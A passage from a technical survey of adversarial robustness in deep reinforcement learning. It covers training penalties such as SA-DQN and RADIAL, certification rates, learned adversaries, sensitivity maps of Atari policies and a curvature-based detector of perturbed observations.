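| Toss a coin at every step | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

The policy that would earn 100 without an adversary earns nothing, because the adversary always shows it a state that leads it to take the wrong action. An optimal policy would have to match or beat every other policy from every state. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, it must always stay, even when it sees state 1, since the adversary could show it state 1 at any time. But then it earns nothing from state 1, where choosing actions by coin toss earns 50. So robust training has no single optimum, at least among policies that react only to the current observation.

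Zhang and colleagues aim instead to limit the damage. They prove that the strongest adversary can lower the return by at most

$$\alpha \, \max_{s}\, \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\, \pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big)$$

where $D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, measures how far the perturbation shifts the policy's action probabilities. For a DQN, the distance is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes. The constant $\alpha$ is very large. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, it comes to 19,802, although no return can exceed 100. For a DQN, the bound is therefore informative only when no perturbation can change the action in any state. It gives a reason to penalise action changes, but it can't tell anyone how much harm a few remaining ones would do.

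### SA-DQN's penalty

SA-DQN keeps the usual Q-learning loss and adds the following penalty, multiplied by a small weight (0.005 to 0.02 in the Atari experiments):

$$\sum_{s} \max\Big\{ \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)}\, \max_{a \neq a^*(s)} Q(\hat{s}, a) - Q(\hat{s}, a^*(s)),\; -c \Big\}$$

The sum runs over the states in a training batch. $a^*(s)$ is the action the network ranks highest on the clean observation, and $a$ is any other action. The difference measures how far the best alternative scores above $a^*(s)$ when the agent receives $\hat{s}$ instead of $s$. The maximum over $\hat{s}$ selects the most damaging observation within the radius.

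Suppose a Pong network gives "up" a Q-value of 2.0 and "down" 1.7 on the clean frame, so $a^*$ is "up". On the most damaging frame within the radius, the values are 1.8 and 1.9, so this state adds 1.9 − 1.8 = 0.1 to the penalty. Training then changes the weights to raise the value of "up" relative to "down" on the perturbed frame.

The constant $c$ sets how large a lead is enough. With $c = 0.1$, worst-case values of 1.85 for "up" and 1.80 for "down" would still leave "up" as the chosen action, but the difference of −0.05 is above −0.1, so training would keep widening the lead. If the values were 1.95 and 1.75, the outer maximum would replace the difference of −0.2 with the constant −0.1, and the state would no longer affect the weights. Without that floor, the network could keep lowering its loss by widening the gaps between Q-values in states that were already safe.

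The penalty does not refer to features, so a network can keep responding to a non-robust feature without being penalised, as long as no perturbation within the radius brings another action's value to within $c$ of the preferred action's value. The penalty also does not depend on whether the preferred action is a good one. It uses $a^*(s)$ much as a classifier's loss uses the correct label, although the network itself chose $a^*(s)$. The penalty also conflicts with the Q-learning loss when two actions are worth nearly the same. If the true values are 2.0 and 1.95, the Q-learning loss favours a gap of 0.05, while the penalty favours a gap of at least 0.1.

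The remaining problem is how to find the worst $\hat{s}$. Zhang and colleagues tried PGD, which finds a bad observation but may miss a worse one, and *convex relaxation*, which computes an upper limit on the difference over all of $B(s)$. Minimising that limit guards against every observation in the set, including ones no attack has found. In RoadRunner, the relaxation version scored about 44,700 under attack, compared with 20,400 for the PGD version. Training the relaxation version took about 50 hours on one graphics card, compared with 15 for a standard DQN. The researchers trained both versions without the penalty for the first quarter of the run, then gradually raised the radius.

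SA-DDQN, the version of the method for Atari agents, uses double Q-learning, in which one network picks the next action and a second estimates its value.

### RADIAL's overlapping intervals

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents RADIAL, which computes a lower and an upper limit for each action's Q-value and penalises overlap between the ranges of different actions. It gets the limits from *interval bound propagation*. In the linear Pong example, changing every pixel by up to 1/255 could shift the weighted sum by up to 0.28 in either direction. Interval bound propagation calculates such a range for every unit in the first layer, uses those ranges to calculate the ranges in the second layer, and continues through the network to the Q-values.

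For a single weighted sum, the range contains exactly the values an adversary can produce. In a deep network the ranges are too wide, because the method assumes each unit can reach its extreme independently of the others. For example, two units that copy the same pixel always have the same value, but their separate ranges would allow them to differ by twice the radius.

With $\underline{Q}$ and $\overline{Q}$ for the lower and upper limits, the penalty is

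$$\sum_{y} Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\cdot \max\big(0,\; \overline{Q}(s,y) - \underline{Q}(s,a) + \eta\big)$$

Here $a$ is the action that the agent took, $y$ runs over the other actions, and $Q_{\text{diff}}$ is the amount by which $a$ beats $y$ on the clean observation (zero if it doesn't). The margin $\eta$ is half of $Q_{\text{diff}}$. In the Pong example, let "up" range from 1.8 to 2.2 and "down" from 1.5 to 1.9. The clean difference is 0.3 and the margin 0.15, so the penalty is

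$$0.3 \times (1.9 - 1.8 + 0.15) = 0.075$$

If "down" instead had a clean value of only 0.5 but the same upper limit of 1.9, the clean difference would be 1.5 and the penalty would be 1.5 × (0.1 + 0.75) ≈ 1.28, or 17 times as much. If 1.8 and 1.9 were also the values on the worst single frame, SA-DQN's penalty would be 0.1 in both cases. RADIAL's weighting therefore avoids much of the conflict over near-equal actions, since confusing them reduces the agent's return only slightly. However, RADIAL's limits are more pessimistic. The lowest value for "up" and the highest for "down" may come from different frames, so RADIAL can penalise an overlap that no single perturbation could produce.

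### Scores in four Atari games

Oikarinen and colleagues compared SA-DQN and RADIAL with a standard DQN on the four games that Zhang and colleagues had used. Both methods trained with a radius of 1/255. The attack was ten steps of PGD on every frame, and each score is the mean of 20 episodes.

| Game | Training | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Standard | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.9 |
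| | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.8 |
| | RADIAL | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | Standard | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| | RADIAL | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| BankHeist | Standard | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
| | RADIAL | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
| RoadRunner | Standard | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
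| | RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

Changing each pixel by one grey level cuts the standard agents' scores from full to almost nothing, while the robust agents lose hardly any points. Zhang and colleagues' tests of SA-DQN gave much the same result, and running PGD for 50 steps instead of ten did not lower the scores further. Robust training reduced scores in ordinary play only slightly, by at most about four points in Freeway and 7% in BankHeist. RADIAL also trained faster than SA-DQN, taking 17 hours on Oikarinen and colleagues' hardware against 35.

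Results beyond the training radius vary a lot. At five times that radius, SA-DQN kept most of its score in BankHeist but collapsed in Pong and RoadRunner. This is consistent with the training penalty, which does not penalize a fragile response that starts to matter only outside the radius, at 2/255.

The table provides only limited evidence. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers chose these four games because they are easy for Q-learning. The attack is also weaker than it could be, because PGD is used to cause any change of action rather than a harmful one. In Freeway, the attack sometimes raised the score.

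The network and the learning algorithm also affect robustness. Oikarinen and colleagues' A3C agent, which had no robust training, won every point in Pong under perturbations of 3/255, although Kos and Song had successfully attacked a different A3C Pong agent with smaller ones. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute their agent's resistance to the max-pooling layers in its network, which filter out many small changes, and to the randomness in A3C's training.

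RADIAL also helped on levels the agent had not seen in training. In Fruitbot, from the ProcGen set of games with computer-generated levels, both a RADIAL agent and a standard one scored about 26 on new levels. Under attack at 5/255, the RADIAL agent scored 25.8 and the standard agent 8.5. In Jumper, however, RADIAL lowered the score without an attack from 8.7 to 6.6 on the training levels.

### What "certified" covers

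Convex relaxation bounds the effect of every perturbation in the set, so it can sometimes prove that none of them will change the policy's action. Zhang and colleagues report the *action certification rate*, the share of steps in the test episodes that have such a proof. For SA-DQN with perturbations of up to 1/255, the rate was 100% in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner.

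Each of these certificates covers only one action, in one state that the agent reached during the test, for changes of at most one grey level per pixel. It doesn't show that the action was good, since an agent that always pressed the same button would have all its actions certified. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the term "certified defense" for this kind of training because they consider it misleading when the method provides no certificates for unseen data.

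A certified action also doesn't generally mean a certified return. If every action in an episode has a certificate, though, no allowed perturbation can change the agent's actions, so the score from that particular start is guaranteed, as in the Pong tests. If some steps lack a certificate, finding the worst score would require playing out every possible sequence of actions. With 20 such steps and three possible actions at each, that is $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion games.

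Oikarinen and colleagues therefore suggest a shortcut, the *greedy worst-case reward*. At each step it uses the interval limits to list the actions that a perturbation might cause, and makes the agent take the one with the lowest Q-value. In RoadRunner at 1/255, SA-DQN scored 44,300 under PGD but 0 on this measure, while RADIAL scored about 45,000 on both. The zero means that SA-DQN's high score under PGD shows only that PGD failed to find a better attack, without proving that none exists. There may still be no better attack, because the list may include actions that no real perturbation can cause. A high score on this measure isn't a guarantee either, since the action with the lowest Q-value at one step may not lead to the lowest final score.

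Certification rates at small perturbations also poorly predict how a policy performs under larger ones. In Pong, SA-DQN had certificates for all its actions at 1/255 but lost by almost 20 points at 5/255, while RADIAL had certificates for 89% of its actions at 1/255 and won every point at 5/255.

It is possible to certify a return directly, at the cost of changing the policy. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, add random Gaussian noise to every observation before the policy sees it. A small perturbation then shifts the distribution of noisy observations only slightly, which limits how far the distribution of whole episodes can move. From this they derive a lower bound on

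$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right] \approx \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\text{Var}[R]$$

where $R$ is the return and $\beta$ is negative, so that unpredictable returns count for less. With a mean return of 100, a variance of 100 and $\beta = -0.1$, the value is about 95. It never exceeds the mean, so a lower bound on it is a lower bound on the expected return too.

This guarantee holds for the noisy policy, not the original one, and its radius has a different meaning because it limits the total perturbation over the whole episode. Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 frame by 1/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length about 0.33. Over 1,000 steps, this adds up to $0.33 \times \sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 10$, so a certificate would need a budget of about 10 to cover the attack that SA-DQN trains against. In September 2026 experiments on standard control tasks and a machine-replacement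 problem, Li and colleagues found that training a policy to avoid risk generally raised the certified bound, especially for larger budgets, but that too much risk aversion lowered it again.

### Training against an adversary that learns

SA-DQN and RADIAL treat each observation separately. An adversary that plans ahead can do more harm by steering the agent into bad situations over many steps. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2021) shows how to train such an adversary. When the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary can treat it as part of the environment, so training the adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary sees the true state, chooses a perturbation as its action, and receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed. This training requires no access to the agent's weights or gradients.

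The learned adversary was tested on simulated walking robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with agents trained by PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts action probabilities directly. In the Ant task, a standard agent scored 5,687 without an attack and 268 under the strongest attack from the 2020 paper. The learned adversary reduced its score to −872 by making the robot walk the wrong way. An agent trained with SA-PPO, the PPO version of the 2020 penalty, scored 4,292 without an attack, 3,412 under the older attack and 2,511 under the learned adversary. The older attacks had therefore made both agents look more robust than they were.

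*Alternating training with learned adversaries* (ATLA) updates the adversary against the current agent, then the agent against the current adversary, and repeats. The adversary changes only the agent's observations, unlike an opponent that acts in the game itself.

Zhang and colleagues designed ATLA to address a weakness that SA-DQN's penalty doesn't. They built a small grid world with a goal and several traps and computed the best policy as a lookup table rather than a neural network, so it had no learned features. An adversary that could shift the agent's observed position by one cell still made it run into a trap repeatedly, because the agent couldn't know where it was. A policy with memory could narrow down its position from earlier observations and moves, and it earned close to the full reward. ATLA's best agents therefore used an LSTM, a type of network that carries information from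 step to step.

| Lowest mean score under any attack | Standard PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 1,076 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 2,908 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| Ant | −872 | 2,511 | 716 | 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | 3,028 | 2,485 | 4,806 |

The combination performed best in all four tasks, which supports the idea that the two methods address different weaknesses. In Ant, which has the most inputs (111), the penalty alone did far better than the learned adversary alone. Zhang and colleagues (2021) did not test ATLA on Atari, where they think the network is probably the main weakness. That would favour penalties like SA-DQN's.

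### Methods from 2026

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports that training a second agent roughly doubles the computation. Earlier researchers had looked for ways to plan ahead with less computation. In PA-ATLA, the adversary only chooses a target action for the agent, and a gradient-sign step finds a perturbation that pushes the agent toward it. WocaR-RL drops the adversary and trains an extra network to estimate the worst-case return. The 2026 paper's method, Advis, estimates the worst-case return from episodes the agent has already played, so it needs neither an adversary nor an extra network.

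Advis uses interval-style bounds to work out a worst-case policy, which gives good actions the lowest probability that a perturbation could cause and bad actions the highest. It then reweights each episode by how much more or less likely the worst-case policy would be to take the same actions. If an attack could lower the probability of each of three good actions from 0.8 to 0.6, the weight would be $(0.6/0.8)^3 \approx 0.42$. Over 50 such actions, the weight would be less than one in a million, and the estimate would depend on a handful of episodes. Andam and colleagues therefore use short stretches of play, cap extreme weights and increase the radius gradually. They report that Advis had better worst-case performance on MuJoCo tasks than the earlier methods they compared it with.

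Perhaps more importantly, Andam and colleagues found that the settings that produce the strongest learned adversary against one agent often produce a weak one against another, so an agent tested against only a few adversaries can look robust by chance. They trained 2,328 adversaries against each agent, while earlier papers typically used 30 to 200. The Atari scores above come from tests using only PGD, and they might be lower under a search on this scale.

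Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, question the fixed radius. On open ground an agent may cope with losing nearly all of its observation for a while, but on a narrow bridge the same attack makes the task impossible, and the agent learns nothing from it. A radius small enough for the bridge would be too easy everywhere else. Their January 2026 method adjusts the strength of the attack so that a fraction $\alpha$ of what is at stake remains achievable:

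$$Q_{\text{attacked}} \geq Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q_{\text{clean}} - Q_{\text{worst}})$$

Each of the three is the Q-value of the best policy for its conditions. If an action is worth 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, then with $\alpha = 0.3$ the attack must leave the agent able to obtain at least 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 44. In practice, a trained network estimates the return for each attack strength, and the method uses these estimates to choose the strength. Schott and colleagues found that agents trained with intermediate values of $\alpha$ withstood a wider range of perturbations than those trained with a fixed or randomly chosen radius, and did as well as before in ordinary play.

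All these methods try to build robustness into what the agent learns, but robustness can also come from how the agent uses its Q-values at test time. In *belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning*, an earlier method, the agent keeps a list of the possible true states that fit its observations and actions so far, and takes the action with the best worst-case value over that list. Suppose the ball could be in either of two places. If "up" is worth 2.0 in one case and 0.2 in the other, while waiting is worth 1.0 or 0.9, the agent waits, because 0.9 is the better worst case. The method applies the same worst-case rule during training, so it is hard to tell whether the protection comes from training or from how the agent chooses actions at test time.

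In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (November 2026), Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng separated the effect of choosing actions with the pessimistic rule from the effect of learning pessimistic Q-values. They trained a variant that uses the pessimistic rule to collect data under attack but learns ordinary Q-values. They tested both the ordinary and the pessimistic Q-values with the pessimistic rule and with the usual rule of taking the highest-valued action. In two grid worlds and CartPole, a simple balancing task, most of the protection came from using the pessimistic rule at test time. Learning pessimistic values added a smaller gain in one grid world and no measurable gain in the other. Under the usual rule, the variant did about as well against attacks as standard Q-learning, even though it had trained on attacked observations.

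The pessimistic rule requires a search at every step, and in the simpler grid world it made the agent too cautious when no one was attacking. But it did protect the variant with ordinary Q-values. In these small tasks, at least, an agent could withstand attacks even though its Q-values were about as easy to exploit as a standard agent's.

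## How can non-robust features be detected in a trained policy?

Researchers have looked for the patterns a policy depends on by blacking out pixels, studying the smallest perturbations that change an action, and combining gradients from whole episodes. A high score under attack doesn't identify these patterns. Other researchers look for signs that someone has tampered with an observation, whatever features the policy has. Most of the results on Atari come from Korkmaz, and only some of them cover adversarially trained policies.

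### Blacking out one pixel at a time

Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, compared standard double Q-learning policies with SA-DDQN policies in four Atari games. One of the paper's methods, KMAP, sets a single pixel of the observation $s$ to zero, which is black, and checks whether the agent now prefers another action. With $Z_{i,j}(s)$ for the altered frame and $a^*$ for the preferred action, the value of the map at that pixel is

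$$\mathcal{K}(i,j) = Q\big(s,\, a^*(s)\big) - Q\big(s,\, a^*(Z_{i,j}(s))\big)$$

Blacking out a pixel can change which action the network ranks highest. The pixel's score is the difference between the Q-values of the old and new top actions, both taken from the original frame. For example, if a Pong network gives "up" 2.0 and "down" 1.7, and blacking out a pixel makes "down" the top action, that pixel scores 0.3. If "up" is still the top action, the pixel scores zero, even if the gap between the two actions has shrunk to almost nothing.

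HMAP, a second method, also registers changes that leave the action the same. It turns the Q-values into action probabilities $\pi$ with a softmax function and computes the cross-entropy between the probabilities before and after:

$$\mathcal{H}(i,j) = -\sum_{a} \pi(s,a)\, \log \pi\big(Z_{i,j}(s), a\big)$$

To compare maps, Korkmaz divides the sum of the absolute values by the Euclidean length:

$$S(\mathcal{K}) = \frac{\|\mathcal{K}\|_1}{\|\mathcal{K}\|_2}$$

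A lower score means a sparser map. If $k$ pixels have the same nonzero value and the rest are zero, the score is $k/\sqrt{k} = \sqrt{k}$, so squaring the score gives a rough count of the pixels that matter. A uniform 84 by 84 map scores 84, the highest possible. Korkmaz also applies a softmax to the map and computes the entropy, which for a uniform map is $\ln 7{,}056 \approx 8.86$.

| Game | Training | KMAP sparsity | Squared | KMAP entropy | HMAP sparsity | HMAP entropy |
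|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Standard | 53.7 | 2,887 | 8.83 | 84.0 | 8.86 |
| | SA-DDQN | 20.5 | 419 | 0.08 | 83.9 | 0.57 |
| BankHeist | Standard | 38.4 | 1,475 | 0.01 | 84.0 | 8.86 |
| | SA-DDQN | 4.9 | 24 | 0.00 | 84.0 | 0.54 |
| RoadRunner | Standard | 33.1 | 1,099 | 1.23 | 84.0 | 8.86 |
| | SA-DDQN | 11.3 | 128 | 0.70 | 84.0 | 8.86 |
| Pong | Standard | 49.8 | 2,480 | 8.86 | 84.0 | 8.86 |
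| | SA-DDQN | 2.0 | 4 | 8.57 | 84.0 | 8.86 |

HMAP's sparsity score is close to that of a blank map in every game. This is mostly because HMAP scores pixels by cross-entropy, which is not zero for two identical distributions. Suppose the agent gives three actions probabilities of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. A pixel with no effect scores 1.0967, and one that shifts the first two probabilities to 0.35 and 0.34 scores 1.0970. The differences between pixels are hidden by the large constant included in every score. Subtracting the score of the unaltered frame would have removed this constant.

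The entropy figures are also hard to use because they depend on the size of the values as well as their pattern. One pixel takes half the weight in the softmax only if its value exceeds all the others by about 8.9. SA-DDQN's Pong map can therefore have the equivalent of four active pixels and still have an entropy close to the maximum, which a uniform map would reach.

KMAP's sparsity score is lower after adversarial training in all four games, meaning that the maps are sparser. The score does not measure the total amount of vulnerability. For example, a policy with four pixels that each have a KMAP value of 0.1 is safer than one with 2,500 such pixels, and its map is also sparser. Successful SA-DDQN training should produce sparser maps, because its penalty discourages changes of action and KMAP is zero wherever the action stays the same.

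The locations on the maps are more informative. In RoadRunner, the standard policy was most sensitive along several rows of the screen that the agent cannot visit, while the SA-DDQN policy was most sensitive along a column elsewhere. In Freeway, the standard policy's sensitive pixels were where the agent moves, while the SA-DDQN policy's sensitive pixels formed a regular grid. Korkmaz concludes that adversarial training removes sensitivity to some non-robust features and creates sensitivity to others. In BankHeist, though, both policies had a similar small cluster of sensitive pixels, and the two clusters were only a few pixels apart. The standard policy's cluster was on the fuel gauge, and the player loses a life when the fuel runs out.

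Sensitivity to a pixel is not always a defect, since a good player should watch the fuel gauge. This also weakens the RoadRunner example, because a part of the screen that the agent can't enter may still display something useful. Two standard policies trained from different random weights might also have different maps. Without comparing such policies, it's hard to tell how much of the shift in RoadRunner and Freeway comes from adversarial training.

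A more basic problem is that blacking out a pixel may not be a small change. A pixel at grey level 200 changes by 200 levels, while SA-DDQN trains against changes of one level. A pixel that is already black doesn't change, so KMAP scores it zero however much the policy depends on it. KMAP therefore can't establish that a feature is non-robust in the usual sense, and a sensitive pixel in an SA-DDQN policy doesn't contradict SA-DDQN's guarantee.

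Work on image classifiers has raised similar doubts about deleting pixels. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) shows that deletion can produce images unlike any in the training data, and that tests based on such changes often fail to distinguish valid maps of important pixels from random ones. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that replacing pixels with a fixed value can distort the results, and that judging such maps by eye is not enough. For policies, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes blurring a small area around each pixel instead, and lists choosing a suitable perturbation for each task as a topic for further research. *Representation Convergence* (2025) alters whole frames with small random-weight networks. On several ProcGen games, policies trained by mutual distillation, in which networks learn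 partly from each other, reacted much less to these changes than ordinary PPO policies.

KMAP also relies on the network's own estimate of how much worse a different action would be. Korkmaz (2026) argues in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* that adversarial training can distort these estimates, and proves in a small linear example that a penalty like SA-DDQN's can favour Q-values that rank the inferior actions in the wrong order. If so, the same KMAP value may correspond to different real losses in adversarially trained and standard policies.

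### The frequencies of minimal perturbations

In the 2021 paper's other experiment, Korkmaz used the Carlini–Wagner method to find the smallest perturbations that make the agent switch actions, and kept only those that changed every pixel by less than 1/255. Korkmaz then applied a Fourier transform, which splits a perturbation into waves of different spatial frequencies. Brightening the whole frame evenly has a frequency of zero, and a checkerboard of single pixels has the highest possible frequency. Korkmaz added up the energy at each frequency and averaged it over the perturbations.

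In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the perturbations for SA-DDQN policies had more of their energy at low frequencies than those for standard policies. This result, which doesn't rely on blacking anything out, fits the idea that adversarial training changes which patterns a policy depends on.

Korkmaz suggests that adversarially trained policies may be more sensitive to low-frequency changes. But their minimal perturbations would also shift to lower frequencies if training had only removed the easier high-frequency attacks. Suppose a standard policy switches actions after a high-frequency perturbation of length 1 or a low-frequency one of length 4, so its minimal perturbation is high-frequency. If adversarial training raises these lengths to 10 and 5, the minimal perturbation becomes low-frequency, even though the policy now withstands low-frequency changes slightly better. Telling the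 two cases apart would require measuring the smallest successful perturbation separately at each frequency.

Korkmaz also reports that these perturbations overcame SA-DQN's certified defence at the certified radius. Since no attack can break a valid certificate, the perturbations must have succeeded in states, or against trained networks, that lacked one. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' results in RoadRunner, where fewer than half the steps had certificates, but harder to reconcile with their results in Freeway, where they reported certificates for every step.

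The method works on one observation at a time and counts any switch of action as a success. It shows that a small change to an observation can alter the agent's action, but not that the switch lowers the agent's score or that the same change works in other states.

### One direction for a whole episode

Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looks for a pattern to which a policy is sensitive in many states. The method, RA-NLD (robustness analysis via non-Lipschitz directions), starts from the observations the agent meets while playing. For each observation $s_i$ it computes a loss, which is low when the agent strongly prefers its usual action:

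$$J(s_i, s_g) = -\log \pi\big(s_g,\, a^*(s_i)\big)$$

Here $s_g$ is a nearby observation, and $\pi$ again comes from a softmax over the Q-values. The gradient $g_i$ of this loss at $s_g = s_i$ is the direction in which a small change weakens the preference fastest. RA-NLD then averages the outer products of the gradients,

$$\mathcal{L}(S) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\, g_i^\top$$

and returns the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, $\mathcal{G}_S$. Of all directions of length 1, this is the one along which the squared slope of the loss is largest on average. It has the same shape as an observation, so Korkmaz can display it as an image.

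A case with two pixels and two steps shows why the method doesn't simply average the gradients. Let the gradients be $(3, 1)$ and $(-1, -3)$. Their average is $(1, -1)$. The average outer product is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 3 & 9 \end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 8, for the direction $(1, 1)$, and 2, for $(1, -1)$. So the policy is most sensitive when both pixels increase or decrease by the same amount, while the simple average points in the direction to which the policy is least sensitive.

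Outer products also discard the sign of the slope. In the example, brightening both pixels weakens the agent's preference at the first step, where the slope is positive, but strengthens it at the second, where the slope is negative. A large eigenvalue therefore means that the agent's preferences are unstable along that direction, but adding the direction to every observation might do less harm than expected from the eigenvalue. Showing that the direction is sensitive in the stricter sense requires measuring the return, as Korkmaz did in the 2022 experiments.

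To compare the patterns from two sets of observations, Korkmaz defines the *feature correlation quotient*:

$$\Lambda(S', S) = \frac{\sum_i (g_i \cdot v')^2}{\sum_i (g_i \cdot v)^2}$$

Here $v$ and $v'$ are the main directions for $S$ and $S'$, and the $g_i$ are the gradients from $S$. The quotient compares the squared slope of the loss on $S$ along the two directions. It is 1 if $v'$ works as well as $v$ on $S$, and 0 if $v'$ has no effect there. In the two-pixel example, if a second run gave the direction $(1, 0)$, the quotient would be 5/8, or about 0.63.

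Korkmaz collected observations over ten episodes and compared undisturbed play with a second undisturbed run, with play under four attacks, and with play under five natural changes to the picture. (DeepFool, one of the attacks, repeatedly steps towards the nearest point where a linear approximation of the network would change its output. The Nesterov attack is an iterated gradient attack with momentum.)

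| Second set of observations | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Nesterov momentum | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| DeepFool | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Elastic net | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Compression artifacts | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
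| Rotation | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Perspective | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Blur | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The top row is the control, which compares two runs of the same policy with no interference. In Pong it is only 0.49, because the runs gave such different directions that the one from the second run captured only about half of the available squared slope in the first. The result for a change of perspective, 0.43, is hard to distinguish from the control, and compression had no measurable effect. The Carlini–Wagner attack lowered the quotient to 0.04, which is far too low to be ordinary variation. In Freeway the control is 0.99, so even a moderate drop is meaningful, and rotation altered the pattern far more than any of the four attacks did.

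In undisturbed Pong, the image of the standard policy's main direction highlights the area where the agent's paddle moves. With compression, it highlights the same area with the signs reversed. The reversal does not matter, because multiplying an eigenvector by −1 gives an equivalent eigenvector, and the quotient has the same value for both.

Korkmaz reports that the patterns for SA-DDQN policies are much more tightly concentrated than those for standard policies and lie in different places. This is the most direct evidence from RA-NLD that adversarially trained policies still have correlated sensitivities. However, the comparison between training methods was made by looking at the images, not with the quotient. The Pong control also suggests that some of the difference in location in that game could be variation between runs.

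The Fourier transforms of these directions give further evidence of a difference, though it doesn't exactly match the 2021 result. For SA-DDQN policies, the large components were spread more evenly and smoothly over the frequencies, and they extended along the other axis. In 2021 the main difference was a shift to low frequencies. Both results can be right because the two methods measure different things. A minimal perturbation must change an action, while RA-NLD uses slopes at a single point.

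Korkmaz also tracked the squared length of the gradient from state to state. In RoadRunner and Freeway, this value varied much more for the SA-DDQN policy than for the standard policy, with sudden jumps. Korkmaz interprets these jumps as extreme instability in particular states.

Part of the effect may come from the loss. When there are only two actions, $a^*$ and $b$, the gradient is

$$\nabla J = \frac{1 - \pi(a^*)}{T}\,\big(\nabla Q(b) - \nabla Q(a^*)\big)$$

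where $T$ is the softmax temperature. With the same Q-value gradients, a state where the agent gives its preferred action a probability of 0.5 has a gradient 50 times as long as one where it gives 0.99, and 2,500 times as long once squared. SA-DDQN's penalty pushes the values of the best and second-best actions apart. If it succeeds in most states but not all, the states where the actions remain close will stand out as spikes, even if the network's response to pixels is no more erratic than before. Those states are still the easiest to attack, so the spikes are informative. They just don't necessarily mean that adversarial training has made the worst states worse.

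The same squaring affects the main direction, because a state whose gradient is ten times as long as the others' counts 100 times as much in $\mathcal{L}(S)$. If a policy's gradients vary widely in length, the main direction may describe a few critical moments more than the whole episode.

### Detecting an attack during play

One can try to detect when someone is exploiting a policy's weaknesses, rather than list those weaknesses in advance. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) introduces a detector that checks every observation as it arrives. The detector uses the same kind of loss as RA-NLD, $J(s) = -\log \pi(s, a^*)$, but measures its curvature, which is how the slope changes.

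For each observation $s$, the detector does the following:

1. It computes the gradient of $J$ and takes a small step $\eta$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
2. It predicts the loss after the step as if the loss were a straight line, $J(s) + \nabla J(s) \cdot \eta$.
3. It computes the actual loss there, with the action held fixed, and subtracts the prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}(s, \eta) = J(s + \eta) - \big[J(s) + \nabla J(s) \cdot \eta\big]$$

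4. It raises an alarm if the result is more than $t$ standard deviations from the mean in undisturbed play.

This $\mathcal{L}$ is a single number, unlike the matrix in RA-NLD. Suppose the loss is 0.50, the straight-line prediction is 0.70 and the actual value is 0.64. Subtracting the prediction from the actual value gives −0.06, so the loss curves downwards. If ordinary frames average −0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the detector flags a frame with a result of 0.01 because it is seven standard deviations from the average.

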